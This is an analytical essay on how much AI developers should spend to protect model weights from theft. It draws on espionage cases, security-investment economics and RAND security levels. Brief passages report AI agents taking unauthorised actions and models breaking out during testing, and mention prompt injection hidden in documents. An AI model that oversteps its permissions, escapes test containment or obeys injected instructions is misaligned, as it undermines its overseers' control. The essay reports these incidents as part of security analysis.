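Linwei Ding took thousands of pages of technical documents from Google about the hardware and software it uses to train large AI models, rather than model weights. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says that Ding joined Google in 2019 and began the thefts three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

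The espionage charges required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge acquitted him of those charges because the evidence was too weak, but upheld his convictions for theft. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1, Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year. He also has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

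Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This is the defence's account, but nobody has shown publicly that Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, built anything with them, and designs for a supercomputer are of little use to anyone who can't afford to build one. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Zhisuan received seed capital from a Chinese start-up programme, and that the United States imposed sanctions on both in October.

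Ding's light sentence could make insiders cheaper to recruit. The earlier estimate of a $5 million to $10 million bribe assumed an expected loss of $3.6 million in pay. With a sentence like his, that loss falls to about $500,000, though a conviction would also make it hard for the insider to find another job in the industry.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) includes China's difficulties with jet engines in a broader argument that advanced weapons have become too complex for copying to save time or money. It compares China with Germany before the First World War. Germany soon built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to build fighters as good as America's, even though its spies could steal documents from the other side of the world.

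One reason is that the parts of a complex machine affect each other. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might interfere, and one with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000. The original makers find out which pairs cause trouble by building, testing and failing. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and experience that they could not fully explain in a document. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

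Small mistakes matter a great deal in such machines, and a copied engine that is 99% right can still be unsafe to fly. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, a 2019 article in The Diplomat by the same authors, points out that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

Other scholars doubted that this would hold China back for long. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, debated the argument in the journal that had published it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that China might match American military technology even though the Soviet Union never had. Events since then give both sides some support. By 2021 China was flying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines, but only after decades of work. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint American-French venture.

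Gilli and Gilli also set a demanding standard, asking whether a copier can equal the best American weapons. But a company can make money from a copy that is good enough, and CXMT did not need to overtake Samsung to take customers from it. A copier can also get around the problem of tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it, as CXMT did.

### Why weights are easier to copy than engines

Stolen weights are a finished product, whereas a thief who steals the drawings of an engine still has to learn how to make one. The weights already contain the results of the developer's trial and error, so a copy works even if nobody who stole it understands why. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore hardly applies to using stolen weights, except for the work of getting an unfamiliar model to run efficiently on the available chips.

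Sinovel's theft is the closest precedent in the table. The company stole working software, already owned the machines to run it on, and could use it within months. A thief who steals model weights and has enough chips is in a similar position, although the copy loses value faster, only because better models keep appearing. Sinovel still relied on the AMSC engineer to adapt the code to its turbines.

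The thief faces the barrier again when trying to build the next model. A weights file doesn't record which experiments failed, how the developer cleaned its data, or how its staff kept thousands of chips working together for months. A thief can improve a stolen model by training it further, and can use it to help with research, but matching the owner's next model from scratch takes a research team nearly as good as the owner's.

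The East German evidence suggests that such teams would also gain the most. Chinese developers are months behind the American leaders, while East German computer makers were far less productive than their Western rivals and falling further behind. A strong Chinese laboratory could probably learn much more from a stolen model than a country with no AI industry, although both could use it equally well if they had the chips. The East German results suggest that one excellent secret is worth more than thousands of ordinary ones, and the weights of a frontier model would surely have counted as "very valuable".

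Stolen weights lose value quickly because AI progresses quickly. Kao and Tadepalli found that espionage reduced victims' revenue most in industries that spend relatively little on research. They think this is because technology in fast-moving industries soon becomes obsolete anyway. Few industries move faster than AI, so this supports the earlier conclusion that a short open-weight lag limits what a thief can gain. But they measured victims' losses, and a thief could gain a lot in a few months without doing the owner lasting harm.

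### Does copying keep the copier behind?

People often cite Soviet computers as proof that copying a rival's technology keeps a country behind. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union had capable designs of its own, including the BESM-6, but its leaders decided to build copies of the IBM System/360. By the time the copies appeared, IBM had announced the System/370. Soviet designers then had to copy that too, and the country never caught up.

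A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a thief is *d* months behind the leader just after a theft, and its own research moves at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace. After *t* months without another theft, it is

*d* + (1 − *r*)*t*

months behind. In an earlier example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips moved at about a third of the leader's pace. If it starts 2 months behind, it is 10 months behind after a year. If it relies so heavily on theft that it neglects its own research and *r* falls to a fifth, it is 11.6 months behind. But if *r* is 1.2, it catches up after 10 months and then takes the lead.

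Theft therefore gives the copier a better starting point, and its own research determines how far it advances from there. The Soviet Union had a low *r* for many reasons besides copying. Its factories made too few reliable chips and disk drives, its planners gave managers little reason to improve their products, and Western export controls kept out equipment. Copying IBM also gave Soviet users access to a huge amount of existing software. East Germany took part in the same programme, and Glitz and Meyersson estimate that its computer industry would have fallen even further behind without stolen information.

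Other copiers did better. Tupolev, which had copied the B-29, flew two bombers of its own in 1952, the jet-powered Tu-16 and the Tu-95. Japan's Hitachi pleaded guilty in 1983 to conspiring to obtain stolen IBM secrets, but by then it was selling IBM-compatible mainframes that competed with IBM's. Both companies had good engineers who kept designing while they copied.

An AI developer that copies can also fall back on free models, an option Soviet computer makers lacked. If free equivalents appear 6 months after each new model, a thief that falls more than 6 months behind can download one. With *r* at a third, the thief in the example reaches that point after 6 months. It then loses its advantage over honest followers, but it is no worse off than they are unless it has let its own research team decline.

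### The thefts nobody knows about

Apart from the Stasi's files, most evidence about espionage comes from thieves who got caught. Kao and Tadepalli found 164 publicly known espionage attempts against American companies. The thief delivered the information in 126 of them (77%), but Kao and Tadepalli warn that their cases may differ greatly from a typical theft.

Known cases could make theft look less profitable than it is, because disorganised thieves like Ding are more likely to end up in court and may also gain less. Suppose half of all thieves are careful, gain $500 million each and have a 10% chance of exposure. The other half are clumsy, gain $100 million each and have a 50% chance of exposure. The average gain is $300 million, but the average in the cases that become public is about $167 million.

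Known cases can also overstate the typical gain from espionage, because prosecutors and journalists prefer big cases and may ignore thefts that produced nothing, even when the victim notices them. The Stasi's files suggest that such thefts are common, since most of what its informants sent had little measurable effect.

Trade figures avoid some of these problems because they cover whole industries, including companies that nobody has accused. Kao and Tadepalli found that American exports fell by 60% over ten years in industries that Chinese spies had targeted successfully, but that Chinese exports in the same industries did not rise overall. On this evidence, the victims lost far more than the thieves' country gained. However, Chinese exports rose in industries where the spies had failed, which suggests that the two groups of industries differed in other ways. Export figures also leave out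 anything a country makes for its own army or market, which is probably where a state would use a stolen frontier model.

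## How much a developer should spend on protection

Espionage often costs the victim more than the thief gains, so a developer has to start from its own potential losses when deciding how much to spend on security. It also has to consider the thief's potential gain, because that determines how much protection will deter the thief.

### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out what has become the standard model of this decision. A firm loses *H* if a thief succeeds, and spending *z* on security lowers the chance of success to *P*(*z*). The firm wants to make its total expected cost,

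*z* + *P*(*z*)*H*

as small as possible. Each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a thief is certain to try, and the chance of success is

*P*(*z*) = 0.3/(1 + *z*/10)

with *z* in millions of dollars. Spending $10 million halves the chance from 30% to 15%, and another $20 million halves it again. If the theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the first million prevents about $27 million of expected loss. After that, each further dollar prevents 30/(1 + *z*/10)² dollars of loss, which falls to one dollar when *z* reaches about $45 million. The thief then has a 5.5% chance, and the remaining expected loss is $55 million. The total cost is $100 million, compared with $300 million if the developer spends nothing.

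If the theft would cost $10 billion, the best amount to spend is $163 million. A loss ten times as large justifies less than four times the spending, because each further cut in the risk costs more than the last.

A leading developer could plausibly lose $1 billion if its model weights were stolen. Suppose a theft reduced Anthropic's annual sales of roughly $45 billion by a tenth for five months. If half of the lost sales would have been profit, the company would lose about $940 million in profit.

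### The 37% rule and its exceptions

In the example, the developer that could lose $1 billion spends 15% of its expected loss of $300 million. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of function the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without the extra protection.

In the first class, the chance of a breach is *p*₀/(1 + *az*)^*β*, where *p*₀ is the starting chance, *z* is security spending, and *a* and *β* measure how well that spending works. The example belongs to this class and has *β* = 1. When *β* = 1, the limit is 25%.

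In the second class, *p*₀^(1 + *az*), which can also be written as *p*₀e^(−*kz*), every dollar cuts the remaining chance by the same percentage. The best amount to spend is ln(*x*)/*k*, where *x* = *kp*₀*H*, and its share of the expected loss is ln(*x*)/*x*. That share reaches its maximum of 1/e when *x* = e.

Ebel and Mitra (2022) report in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* that later work extended the limit to every function for which each extra dollar cuts the risk by the same percentage as the last or a smaller one. The limit doesn't hold for all functions, though. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers *p*₀(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where spending *b* removes the risk altogether. If *k* is just above 2, the best amount can approach 50% of the expected loss. If *k* is just above 1, it can approach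 100%. For example, a firm that expects to lose $300 million should spend $290 million if that would eliminate the risk.

The limit can also fail when a firm has to spend a lot before the risk starts to fall. Gordon and Loeb assume the firm already has basic security and can improve it a little at a time. But protecting weights from a state may require a new building or a redesign of the software that runs the model. Suppose the developer in the example must spend $200 million before the function above applies. It should then spend $245 million in total, or 82% of its expected loss, which leaves it only about $500,000 better off than spending nothing. If the initial cost were $201 million, it should spend nothing.

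Willemson also sees no reason to assume that any of Gordon and Loeb's functions describes a real firm, and nobody seems to have measured one for an AI developer. If every improvement in the example cost ten times as much, the developer would spend $73 million and accept a 17% chance of theft.

### A thief who can decide not to try

The thief considered so far makes the attempt whatever the odds, but a thief who weighs costs against gains will give up once success becomes too unlikely. In the running example, a successful theft is worth $600 million (*W*) and the attempt costs $90 million, including the expected penalty. Theft is therefore unprofitable when the chance of success is below 90/600, or 15%, and the developer can reduce it to that level for $10 million. A developer that assumed the thief would try regardless would spend $45 million.

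The extra $35 million is useful if the developer has underestimated *W*. At a 5.5% chance of success, theft doesn't pay for anyone who would gain less than about $1.6 billion.

If the thief is a state that would gain $10 billion, perhaps because the model would greatly speed up its research, the chance of success has to fall below 0.9% before the state gives up. Reducing the chance that far costs the developer $323 million.

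| Who bears the loss | Loss from a theft | Best spending without deterrence | Remaining expected loss | Total without deterrence | Cost of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $1 billion | $45 million | $55 million | $100 million | $323 million |
| Society, including the developer | $10 billion | $163 million | $173 million | $336 million | $323 million |

A developer that would lose $1 billion from a theft would rationally spend $45 million on protection, leaving the thief a 5.5% chance of success. If society would lose $10 billion, paying for deterrence would be only narrowly worthwhile, and society would not pay for it if the loss were below about $9.3 billion. If the developer decides alone, society's total expected cost is $593 million, which is $270 million more than deterrence would have cost.

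Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, because it assumes that people care only about the average outcome. A society that particularly fears a very large loss would have a stronger reason to pay for deterrence than these figures suggest.

### Thieves who try again

Ebel and Mitra adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment and let the attacker choose how many attempts to make. The attacker gives up if the defender spends enough, an amount they call the "Price of Deterrence". Depending on the figures, the defender does best by spending that amount, buying partial protection or doing nothing. They find that the best amount is generally well above what Gordon and Loeb's model recommends.

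If the developer spends nothing extra, the thief who would gain $10 billion would find it worthwhile to make ten attempts at $90 million each, with a 97% chance that at least one would succeed. As the developer spends more, the number of worthwhile attempts first rises, reaching about 41 at $114 million, then falls to zero at $323 million. Even the developer that would lose only $1 billion should spend enough to deter such a persistent thief, because spending $45 million would still leave an 84% chance of theft.

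With these figures, the developer should pay for deterrence only if it expects more than about ten theft attempts. One thief is unlikely to make dozens of attempts in the few months before a free equivalent is released, but a total above ten is more plausible if several states are each trying.

The developer can also make each attempt more expensive, which Willemson notes is missing from the original model. If better monitoring doubled the thief's cost to $180 million, the developer could deter the theft by keeping the chance of success below 1.8%, which would cost $157 million instead of $323 million. The monitoring would therefore be worth up to $167 million to a developer set on deterrence.

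### A similar model for AI systems in use

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when deterrence is worth buying for AI systems already in use. The attacks they consider include instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how quickly to find flaws and to repair the system after a successful attack, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in.

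The attacker gives up once the rate of finding flaws multiplied by the rate of repair reaches *gr*/*c*, where *g* is the attacker's gain for each unit of time a flaw stays usable, *r* is how productive its searching is and *c* is the cost of searching. If the speed of repair is fixed, the defender should pay for deterrence only if raising the rate of discovery by one unit costs no more than

*Hc*/(2*gr*)

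where *H* is now the defender's loss per unit of time. Deterrence is therefore worth more to a defender that has a lot to lose compared with what the attacker gains. This agrees with the earlier result for the developer that would lose $1 billion to a thief who would gain $10 billion. When finding flaws costs more than this limit, the defender buys some protection and accepts that attacks will continue, and when it costs much more, the defender buys none.

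Majumdar and Chavan's model fits AI weights less well, because a repair ends the attacker's access but can't take back a stolen file. The developer also has little control over when a free equivalent ends the thief's advantage. In one of their numerical examples, deterrence costs about a third more for a defender that can't speed up its repairs.

### The main cost is slower research

A leading developer can easily afford sums like these. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The $323 million for deterrence is 0.4% of that. A hundred more security engineers at the $330,000 median pay mentioned earlier would cost $33 million a year.

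The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that the time a developer loses to security matters more than the money it spends. If fewer employees can use the weights directly, some employees will find it harder to contribute. If a developer divides its research into compartments, fewer people see each problem. A developer can't require security clearances for everyone, because many of its most important researchers are not American citizens. Brundage thinks that a measure that slowed research by 50%, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor, would be untenable for a company only a few months ahead of its rivals.

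Including lost time changes the earlier results considerably. Suppose every dollar of direct spending on security also causes delays that cost three dollars. The developer that could lose $1 billion would then spend only $17 million directly, or $70 million including delays, and accept an 11% chance of theft. Deterring the $10 billion thief would cost society about $1.3 billion, while the best partial protection would bring society's total cost to $653 million. Deterrence was slightly better for society when delays were ignored, but it becomes worse than partial protection once delays add more than about eight cents to each dollar of direct spending.

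### Six weeks as a price

Anthropic has given a rough idea of how much delay a developer will accept. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to other projects, including alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

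Suppose the new model would add 10% to annual sales of $45 billion, and half of the added revenue would be profit. A six-week delay then costs about $260 million. If security accounts for half of the delay, it costs $130 million, nearly three times the $45 million in the earlier example. The real figure could be lower, because researchers can do other useful work during the delay, or higher if customers move to a competitor and stay there.

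The delay also reduces Anthropic's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

Other such delays occurred in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after AI agents took unauthorised actions, and that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Those pauses were unrelated to theft, but they suggest that a leading developer can survive a delay of a few weeks.

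### Protecting the weights and little else

Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks developers can't stop the most capable states from stealing AI systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage takes this view seriously because attackers need to succeed only once and have broken into some very well-guarded places. But Brundage thinks developers could protect the weights of their most important models at an acceptable cost.

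The main reason, which RAND also gave, is that few people need the file itself. A developer could therefore keep the weights in a secure system that releases the model's answers but never the file. Brundage compares this with protecting the private keys that secure internet traffic. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people around the world rely on them every day.

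Brundage expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets, which leak more easily than weights, would be too expensive. Gordon and Loeb reach a similar conclusion about information that is very hard to protect. Under the second of their assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, protection can be worthwhile only for moderately vulnerable information. In one of their examples, a firm should protect information whose chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%, and spend nothing on information outside that range.

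Protecting only the weights seems sensible, but the comparison with private keys is a little too optimistic. A key is a tiny file that can stay inside a few special devices, whereas a large model has to run on thousands of chips, often in several data centres. Confidential computing could protect the model there by keeping data encrypted, so that even the people running the machines can't read it. But Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, said that it did not yet work for weights of that size. Brundage also doesn't estimate how much the whole vault would cost or how much delay it would cause.

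Brundage hopes to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. That is probably more protection than a developer needs when an equivalent model will be available for free within months.

### Losses that fall on other people

If a thief uses a stolen model to break into a bank, most of the loss falls on the bank and its customers. If a rival country uses one to close a technological gap, the loss may fall on the developer's whole country. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) says that cyberattacks and cyber theft impose costs on outsiders, so firms may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society. A University of Maryland report, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), includes such costs in a version of the Gordon-Loeb model. In its example,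 adding $9 billion of losses to others raises the best amount to spend on security from $45 million to $163 million.

Secret thefts widen the difference. Brundage points out that a theft the public never learns of can harm users and national security without directly hurting the company's finances or reputation. If a theft costs the developer $1 billion when it becomes known and nothing when it stays secret, and only one theft in five becomes known, the developer's average loss from a theft falls to $200 million. It would then spend $14 million and leave the thief a 12% chance of success, although the danger to everyone else is unchanged.

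Customers can't easily reward good security either, because they can't see it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms that try to signal their security spending to clients but still invest too little. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that a company providing an AI model to other businesses may underinvest in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not theft, but a developer also can't charge the public for protecting it from a stolen model.

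A developer can also lose more from a theft than society does. If customers leave for a competitor, the competitor gains the revenue that the developer loses. Similarly, if three companies have similar models and a thief needs only one, a company that improves its security may just lead the thief to steal from one of the others. In that case, some of its security spending benefits its shareholders but not society.

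### Research, subsidies, standards and liability

Shared research may be the least controversial remedy, since it lowers the cost of security for every developer. Brundage suggests that governments and charities should pay for research on confidential computing, and for well-documented software that lets staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. No company would capture the full benefit of this work, so each has too little reason to pay for it alone. Countries with good controls on their nuclear weapons have helped others secure theirs for a similar reason.

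A government could also subsidise a developer's spending on protection. In the example, the developer bears only a tenth of the total loss, so the government would have to pay 90% of the bill to raise the developer's spending to $163 million. To get the developer to pay for deterrence instead, the government could offer a grant of about $224 million on condition that the developer spends the full $323 million. The developer would be no worse off than with the level of protection it would choose on its own, and society would avoid $270 million in expected costs. This is difficult because the government has to know what the thief would gain and how much protection is enough.

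Ortutay reports that Amodei's essay calls for a mandate that would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match. The essay also calls for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, which would help because outsiders can't see how good a company's security is. If every developer has to accept the same delay, none of them loses ground to the others, so the delay harms each one less than if it had acted alone. A mandate doesn't help against foreign competitors that ignore it.

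Mandates and liability can work equally well in theory. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, firms invest the efficient amount if the regulator sets a minimum standard or makes them bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. Liability looks weaker for model weights. A court can't hold a developer liable for an undiscovered theft, and the damage from a stolen model may be hard to trace or more than the company can pay. If the developer had to pay the other $9 billion of losses but escaped liability in four out of five cases, it would spend $82 million, about half of the $163 million that would be best for society without deterrence.

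### Too much protection

Strict rules can also do harm. Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise investment in safety, but that strict ones reduce profits and could slow AI adoption or drive a provider out of the market. A security standard that only the largest developers could meet would probably leave fewer competitors. Brundage points out that people benefit a lot from open-weight models, so the public would lose some of those benefits if every developer had to keep its weights private.

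Delays also postpone whatever good the next model would do. A country that slows its own developers to protect their lead may even lose more of that lead than a theft would have taken. Suppose a theft would erase six months of the lead, and the thief has a 30% chance of stealing each new model. The expected loss is 1.8 months per model. A six-week delay that halves the chance of theft saves 0.9 months on the first model but uses up 1.4, so it isn't worthwhile for that model alone. If the improved security also works for the next model, the total saving is 1.8 months, which is more than the delay used up.

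## How much protection is rational at each capability level

A thief would gain far more from some of a developer's models than from others. The table applies the figures from earlier sections to four kinds of model. An attacker gives up once its chance of success falls below the expected cost of the attack divided by the gain from succeeding. The last column gives the lowest security level that seems likely to make the attacker give up.

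| Kind of model | Thief's gain | Developer's loss | Society's loss | Likely attacker | Chance of success that deters it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already matched by an open-weight model | About zero | Under $100 million | About the same | Opportunists | Any | SL2 |
| Released, about six months ahead of open models | $305 million to $600 million | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion | State, standard operation | 16% to 31% | SL3 |
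| Dangerous hacking or biological ability that no open model has | $675 million to $1.05 billion for a state; perhaps $100 million for criminals | $0.9 billion | $5 billion to $12 billion | State, standard operation; criminal group | 9% to 14% for a state; 4% for criminals | SL4 |
| Unreleased, makes AI research five times as fast | $6 billion | $2.3 billion | $18 billion | State, top-priority operation | 18% | SL5 |

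Several of these figures rest on invented probabilities, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the amounts.

### The reasoning behind each row

If a model has a free equivalent, stealing it gains the thief almost nothing. The theft might embarrass the developer, and the thief might learn a few of its methods. Customers still rely on the developer to protect their data and prevent tampering with the model, so ordinary professional security (SL2) makes sense whatever the weights are worth.

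The released model is the one in the running example. The lower figure for the thief's gain applies if the state could distil the model instead of stealing it. The developer's loss is the earlier estimate of about $940 million. Society's loss also includes the state's gain, assuming that a rival's gain harms the developer's country by the same amount.

A standard state operation costs $95 million on the central guesses, including the expected penalty. It loses money on average when the chance of success falls below 31% if the state can distil the model, or 16% if it can't. The central guess for the chance of success against a developer somewhat below SL3 was 45%. Fully reaching SL3 might bring it below 31%, though nobody has measured this, and getting below 16% might also take a few SL4 measures. SL5 would be excessive, because a top-priority operation costs about $1.07 billion and, at a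 45% chance of success, a successful theft would have to gain the state $2.4 billion for the operation to break even.

The state's gain from stealing the dangerous model is based on the measured lags of 6.5 months for hacking and 9 months on private benchmarks. Distillation reduces this gain less at this capability level, because safeguards degrade the answers a distiller most wants. A criminal group's attempt costs about $4 million, including the expected penalty, so a group that could make $100 million with the model would try unless its chance of success was below 4%.

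Most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people other than its developer. RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, a destructive computer worm, cost its victims more than $10 billion. If a theft added a 30% chance of another such attack, the expected harm would be $3 billion. For a model that helps make biological weapons, a 1% chance of an epidemic costing $1 trillion would add $10 billion in expected harm.

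Cutting a state's chance of success from 45% to 10% would then save society $1.6 billion to $4.2 billion, but the developer only about $330 million. If SL4 cost $1.3 billion including delays, as deterrence did in an earlier example, it would be worth the cost to society but not to the developer. SL3 might be enough for a model that is dangerous only in the hands of small groups.

The research model is worth $670 million a month to a rival that spends $2 billion a year on research. The lag calculated earlier for a model held back before release is 11 months, so a thief with a copy running by month 2 gets nine months of use, worth $6 billion. The developer loses a tenth of its sales for a year, and half of that lost revenue would have been profit. The loss to society is the developer's loss plus the rival's gain, plus an expected $10 billion from a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.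 A state with $6 billion to gain could afford a top-priority operation, which SL4 isn't designed to stop.

A model that speeds up research by only 20% would be worth $300 million to the same rival over those nine months, which calls for SL3 unless the model is also valuable or dangerous in other ways. Today's unreleased models may be closer to this level. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Mythos 5 in August, and its researchers were using the stronger one heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic called the stronger model a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

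### When to relax protection

A developer can relax protection of a model once an open-weight model has the same dangerous or valuable ability. A similar score on a general index isn't enough to show this, since Kimi K3 had one but did poorly at hacking. The developer should compare the models on private tests with their safeguards removed, because a thief would remove them.

It is also sensible to keep protection in place for a few months after an open model appears to match the developer's own. Further training can bring out abilities that nobody had noticed in the original model, and the developer can't take back stolen weights.

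When a company relaxes protection for an old model, it should move that model to ordinary servers and keep newer ones on its secure systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each release three or four models a year, so a company that strictly protected every model for a year would have only a handful to guard at a time.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 demand

At SL3, the developer keeps the weights on a small number of dedicated machines. Employees access the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. RAND also recommends planting bait for intruders, running a programme to detect disloyal staff, and hiring an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code to attack it. An intruder should have to get through at least two independent layers of security.

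SL4 has four layers of protection and no longer relies on ordinary software at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. Nobody may bring personal devices near those machines. The security team must be able to find zero-day vulnerabilities itself and have the authority to overrule colleagues who want to skip precautions.

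A limit on outgoing data works best for a model that few people use. The public chatbot in the earlier example needs a limit of at least 80 gigabytes a day, which would let a thief send out Kimi K3's file in about 20 days. If researchers inside the company need only 10 gigabytes a day, the company can set the limit there, and sending out the same file would take 156 days.

At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Eight layers of security protect the weights. Everyone who enters is supervised, and hardware and software come from the developer itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. If something breaks, the developer accepts the outage rather than connecting an outside device to fix it.

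RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) now sets out a more detailed plan. It is a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from leading developers. The plan places the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, where machines run only code that the developer has tested and approved. Researchers elsewhere on the isolated network can run experiments without direct access to the weights. Any transfer too large for the enclave's connection must travel on encrypted physical media.

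That rule could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative in which sites train separately and exchange updates once a day by carrying drives between them. They also ask whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart, like Brundage, thought that government security clearances would not suit AI companies, and added that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. It was also unclear whether a developer could still serve customers at SL5.

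Experts disagree most about the measures that would slow research. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting outgoing data, which some considered one of the best defences available and others considered both useless and crippling.

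### What the levels cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SL3 or SL4 would cost a leading developer. The one rough figure for SL5 comes from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them and run them with private partners.

Much of that money would presumably buy computing power that developers want anyway, since an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion. Suppose the security features add a fifth to that, or $7.6 billion. If they cut the chance of losing the research model from 45% to 10%, they save society $6.4 billion, so they would pay for themselves after protecting two such models, provided they didn't slow research too much.

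A smaller facility that only runs finished models would be cheaper. Nevo recommends starting with pilots of this kind, which could also house a model in an emergency if it turns out to be dangerous after training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that developers could build today with proven technology, including links that physically restrict data to one direction. Because the design has fixed software and few connections, it suits government work and pilot projects better than a popular chatbot.

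### Why the work has to start early

Security at the highest level takes years to build, partly because it depends on other companies' products. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to protect their memory, and the makers of commercial AI chips don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks. A developer that wants better protection has to persuade the chip maker to add it while the next generation is still being designed.

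The task force aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, but a model that requires this level of protection could arrive sooner. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Amodei has said AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the effort was already "probably about three years late".

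Suppose the slowest parts of the work cost $1 billion, and without them a developer would have to run the research model for a year with a 45% chance of theft instead of 10%. The extra risk costs society $6.4 billion, so starting now is worthwhile if there is more than about a 16% chance that the model will arrive before the developer could otherwise be ready.

The developer could instead hold the model back until the security was finished. At the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's six-week delay, waiting two years would cost $4.5 billion in profit, and competitors would almost certainly catch up. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making advanced AI very safe would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

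Developers can start preparing for SL5 before they impose all its restrictions. The task force wants them to build the facilities and order the hardware now, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This postpones the largest drawback, slower research, until a model justifies it. If no such model arrives, the developer loses only the money it spent on preparation.

Thiergart suggests that governments could encourage preparation by offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level. This requires an agreed way to measure security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a standard that starts with current good practice and gets stricter in stages. In August 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, according to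 *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### Where Anthropic stands

The available assessments put leading developers at around SL2 or below SL3. Anthropic's statements suggest that it isn't satisfied with its security. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the company's next models require a higher standard of security than it had when it decided to delay its latest frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

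Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributes break-ins by the company's models during testing partly to "a failure of operational security". The failure was in the testing arrangements and did not involve theft of weights, but it shows that a company with detailed security plans can still make basic mistakes.

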